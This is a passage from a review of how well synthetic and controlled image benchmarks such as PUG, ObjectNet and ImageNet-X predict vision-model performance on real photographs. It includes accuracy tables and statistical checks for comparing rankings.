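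A high overall correlation can also hide reversals between models of similar quality, which users are most likely to be choosing between. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models on degraded videos. Five sizes of Qwen 3.5 ranked in the same order on synthetic and real videos, with larger models doing better. But Gemma 4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B both beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four synthetic driving conditions and lost to it in all four matching real ones.

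Even perfect agreement between synthetic and real rankings is weak evidence when few models are compared. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) found that four models for detecting road debris in drone images ranked in the same order on synthetic and real images. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4 percent of the time. Only the top model's lead was statistically clear, and a random choice would pick that model a quarter of the time. All four models scored lower and produced more false alarms on the synthetic images, so the synthetic test identified the best model but did not reproduce the kinds of mistakes the models made on real images.

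*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tests how well 31 pretrained vision models, including CLIP and several DINO models, represent pose. It uses 162 rendered views of each of 125 objects, all with known rotations. If a model represents pose well, its representation of another image of the object should be most similar to those of the views with the closest rotation. For symmetric objects, the benchmark counts every equivalent rotation as correct, which avoids the ambiguity that affects squares and ellipses in dSprites.

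When the query was also a rendering, the best features came from a layer in the middle of the network. As the images varied more in appearance, the best features came from deeper layers. An evaluator who used renderings to choose a layer could therefore choose the wrong one for photographs. Larger models were also not always better on photographs, where a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters beat a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion.

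Models' scores often change with the source of the images, even when their ranking does not. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) found that models agreed with people less on synthetic street scenes than on photographs, but their ranking was the same on both. In *What's in Common?* (2025), synthetic images were generally harder, possibly because they showed unusual combinations, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

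Image quality can also cause the gap between results on synthetic images and on photographs. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) compared photographs with images from an older and a newer generator, using questions about everyday life in different cultures. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 78 percent on the photographs, 55 percent on the older generator's images and 76 percent on the newer one's. If the model had been tested only on the older generator's images, it would have appeared to lack cultural knowledge.

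### What causes failures in photorealistic scenes

Hofmeijer and colleagues describe using synthetic data as a probe, which means changing one factor of a rendered scene to find the cause of a failure. They note that researchers have explored this use much less than training on such data. They stress that the conclusions depend on how faithfully the simulation represents the real setting.

Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on animal scenes from *PUG* with 50 backgrounds and tested it on scenes with 14 new ones. Its accuracy was more than 99 percent in training and 80 percent in the test. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the other 34 was much lower.

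Showing the network some animals against every background lowered its accuracy. The network may have learned the kind of shortcut that Kempf and colleagues suspected in CLIP, for instance treating a museum as a sign of the few animals shown there in training. But with textures, showing the network at least ten animals in every texture helped it recognize the others.

PUG: ImageNet tests pretrained classifiers without retraining them. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 11 models in the paper, averaged over the settings of each factor. Turning is rotating the object about the vertical axis, and tilting is rolling it to one side.

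| Model | ImageNet photographs | Turning | Tilting | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| ViT-Base, larger pretraining set | 84.3 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
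| CLIP (large) | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The Swin transformer did better than the ViT-Base model on every factor, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and robustness, but this doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Across the 11 models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy across backgrounds is 0.44, but with so few models it would have to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

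Something other than the named factors also lowers the scores. All the models score far below their ImageNet accuracy in every column, so something common to the renderings, such as the 3D object models, may make the objects hard to recognise. To isolate the effect of texture, an evaluator should compare each object in an unusual texture with the same object in its default texture. The very low scores for light need a further check, since an image that is too dark may not show enough to identify the object. All of the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how robust current models are.

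Another PUG set tests whether vision-language models match colours to the right animals. Each picture shows two animals, one red and one blue, and the model chooses between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Ten models chose correctly only 52 to 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The set also contains pictures of single animals, so an evaluator can check whether a model recognises the animals before attributing its errors to colour.

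Controlled images can leave out context that a photograph would include. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) shows the same rendered object upright and rotated, with no background, so only the rotation can explain a difference in accuracy. In a photograph, a kitchen worktop might help a model recognise an upside-down kettle, so rotation could have a smaller effect.

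### Photographs with partial control

Several datasets use photographs and keep some control over the factors of variation. The table lists kinds of dataset and what an evaluator can do with each.

| Images | Who determines the factor values | Same object with one factor changed? | Natural scenes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG renderings | the evaluator | yes | partly |
| Turntable photographs | the experimenter | yes | no |
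| ObjectNet | random instructions to photographers | no | yes |
| ImageNet-X | nobody; people label them afterwards | no | yes |

Photographing objects on a turntable keeps the most control over the factors of variation. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, a 2015 paper, introduced more than 20 million photographs of objects on a motorised turntable. Each object has 1,320 photographs per background, covering every combination of 8 rotations, 11 cameras, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings. However, the photographs still show single objects on a turntable rather than objects in a room.

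*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) ran this kind of experiment with 50,000 photographs taken in people's homes. Workers received randomly chosen instructions on which kind of object to photograph, how to rotate it, where to put it and which camera angle to use. As a result, chairs are no more likely than teapots to appear in a typical place or position. Models trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 percent worse on ObjectNet, although their ranking stayed broadly the same.

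Random instructions break the usual link between an object and its surroundings, much as a complete grid does. But the evaluator can only compare averages over different objects in different homes, not two photographs of the same chair that differ only in the wall behind it. Factors outside the instructions, such as lighting and clutter, also vary. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, points out that the original test gave recognition models whole scenes with several objects instead of just the part containing the target. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore have occurred because it was unclear which object to name.

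ImageNet-X gives up control of the factors altogether. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, asked trained annotators to compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical images of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors made the photograph different. For each factor, the error ratio is

(1 − accuracy on images with that factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images).

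A ratio of 1 means that the factor is no more common among mistakes than elsewhere. For a vision transformer with 84 percent accuracy, the ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory (such as an unusual breed) were between 2.02 and 2.11. The model therefore got about a third of the images with each of these factors wrong, compared with 16 percent overall. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and found similar patterns across different designs and training methods.

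These ratios measure association, so they do not show that changing the texture would change a model's answer. In ImageNet, photographs of dogs vary more than average in pose and background, and less in pattern and colour. A factor can therefore look harmful because it is common in difficult classes. Wrong labels add to the problem, since the original ImageNet labels were least accurate for the factors on which the best models made the most mistakes.

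Results on PUG and ImageNet-X also seem to conflict over which factors matter. The vision transformer in ImageNet-X was robust to pose and brightness but weak on texture. In PUG, ViT-Large did far better with new textures (42.9 percent) than with tilted objects (28.4 percent) or changed light (8.9 percent). The likely reason is that PUG covers a wider range of poses and lighting. People seldom photograph a chair lying on its side or a room in near darkness, but a renderer can easily produce both. A finding that lighting causes failures is therefore incomplete without the range of lighting tested. *SynDORBench* (2026) gives such ranges by testing multimodal models at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres, by day, at night and with night vision. Some smaller models did much worse at 23 metres even in daylight.

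### Checking for a mismatch

Controlled benchmarks differ from ordinary photographs in at least five ways, and an evaluator can check each one separately.

| Difference | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Few factors | A method may do well only because little else varies | Add an unlabelled factor, such as lighting, and see whether the ranking changes |
| Independent factors | Photographs have correlations that can act as shortcuts | Measure the correlations in labelled photographs, copy them in the training split and repeat the test |
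| Clean labels | The correct answer may be unclear in photographs | Have two people label a sample and score the images they disagree on separately |
| No clutter | The model never has to find the object | Score the same photographs whole and cropped to the object |
| Artificial textures | The model may rely on details produced by the renderer | Compare the amount of fine detail in renderings and photographs, then add a few photographs to the training set |

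The last check draws on two observations in the review by Hofmeijer and colleagues. Synthetic images tend to vary less in fine detail than photographs, and adding even a few real images to a synthetic training set often improves object detectors substantially. This may be because the real images stop the model from relying on flaws in the renderings. If a few photographs close most of the gap, the encoder probably already had the necessary features but was using them badly.

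The most direct check is to photograph a small set of scenes, render them with the same factor values, and test the model on both versions. *CVT-Bench* (2026) asks the same kinds of questions about changes of viewpoint in 100 rendered scenes and 100 real rooms, but the scenes and rooms are not matched pairs.

Matched pairs need fewer images than two unrelated sets. Suppose a model is right on both versions of 130 scenes out of 200, only on the rendering in 30, only on the photograph in 10, and on neither in 30. Its accuracy is 80 percent on renderings and 70 percent on photographs. The standard error of the 10-point difference is

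√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/200) / 200,

or about 3.1 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 images it would be about 4.3 points.

The matched set needs both familiar and new pairings to show whether an explanation found with renderings also holds for photographs. If accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent on renderings and from 80 to 47 percent on photographs, new pairings cause a similar loss in both, even though the photographs are harder overall. If it falls only from 80 to 78 percent on photographs, the cause found with renderings matters little there. Not every failure on photographs is due to the camera. Most methods that Gamella and colleagues tested with their optical apparatus also failed on simpler synthetic data.

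The evaluator can use the same photographs to compare models, but needs enough models for the rank correlation to be informative. With five models and two separate swaps between neighbours, the squared rank differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. However, 8 of the 120 possible orders agree at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result about 7 percent of the time. Including a very weak model would raise the correlation without helping anyone choose between the good ones, so the evaluator should also calculate it for the strongest models alone.
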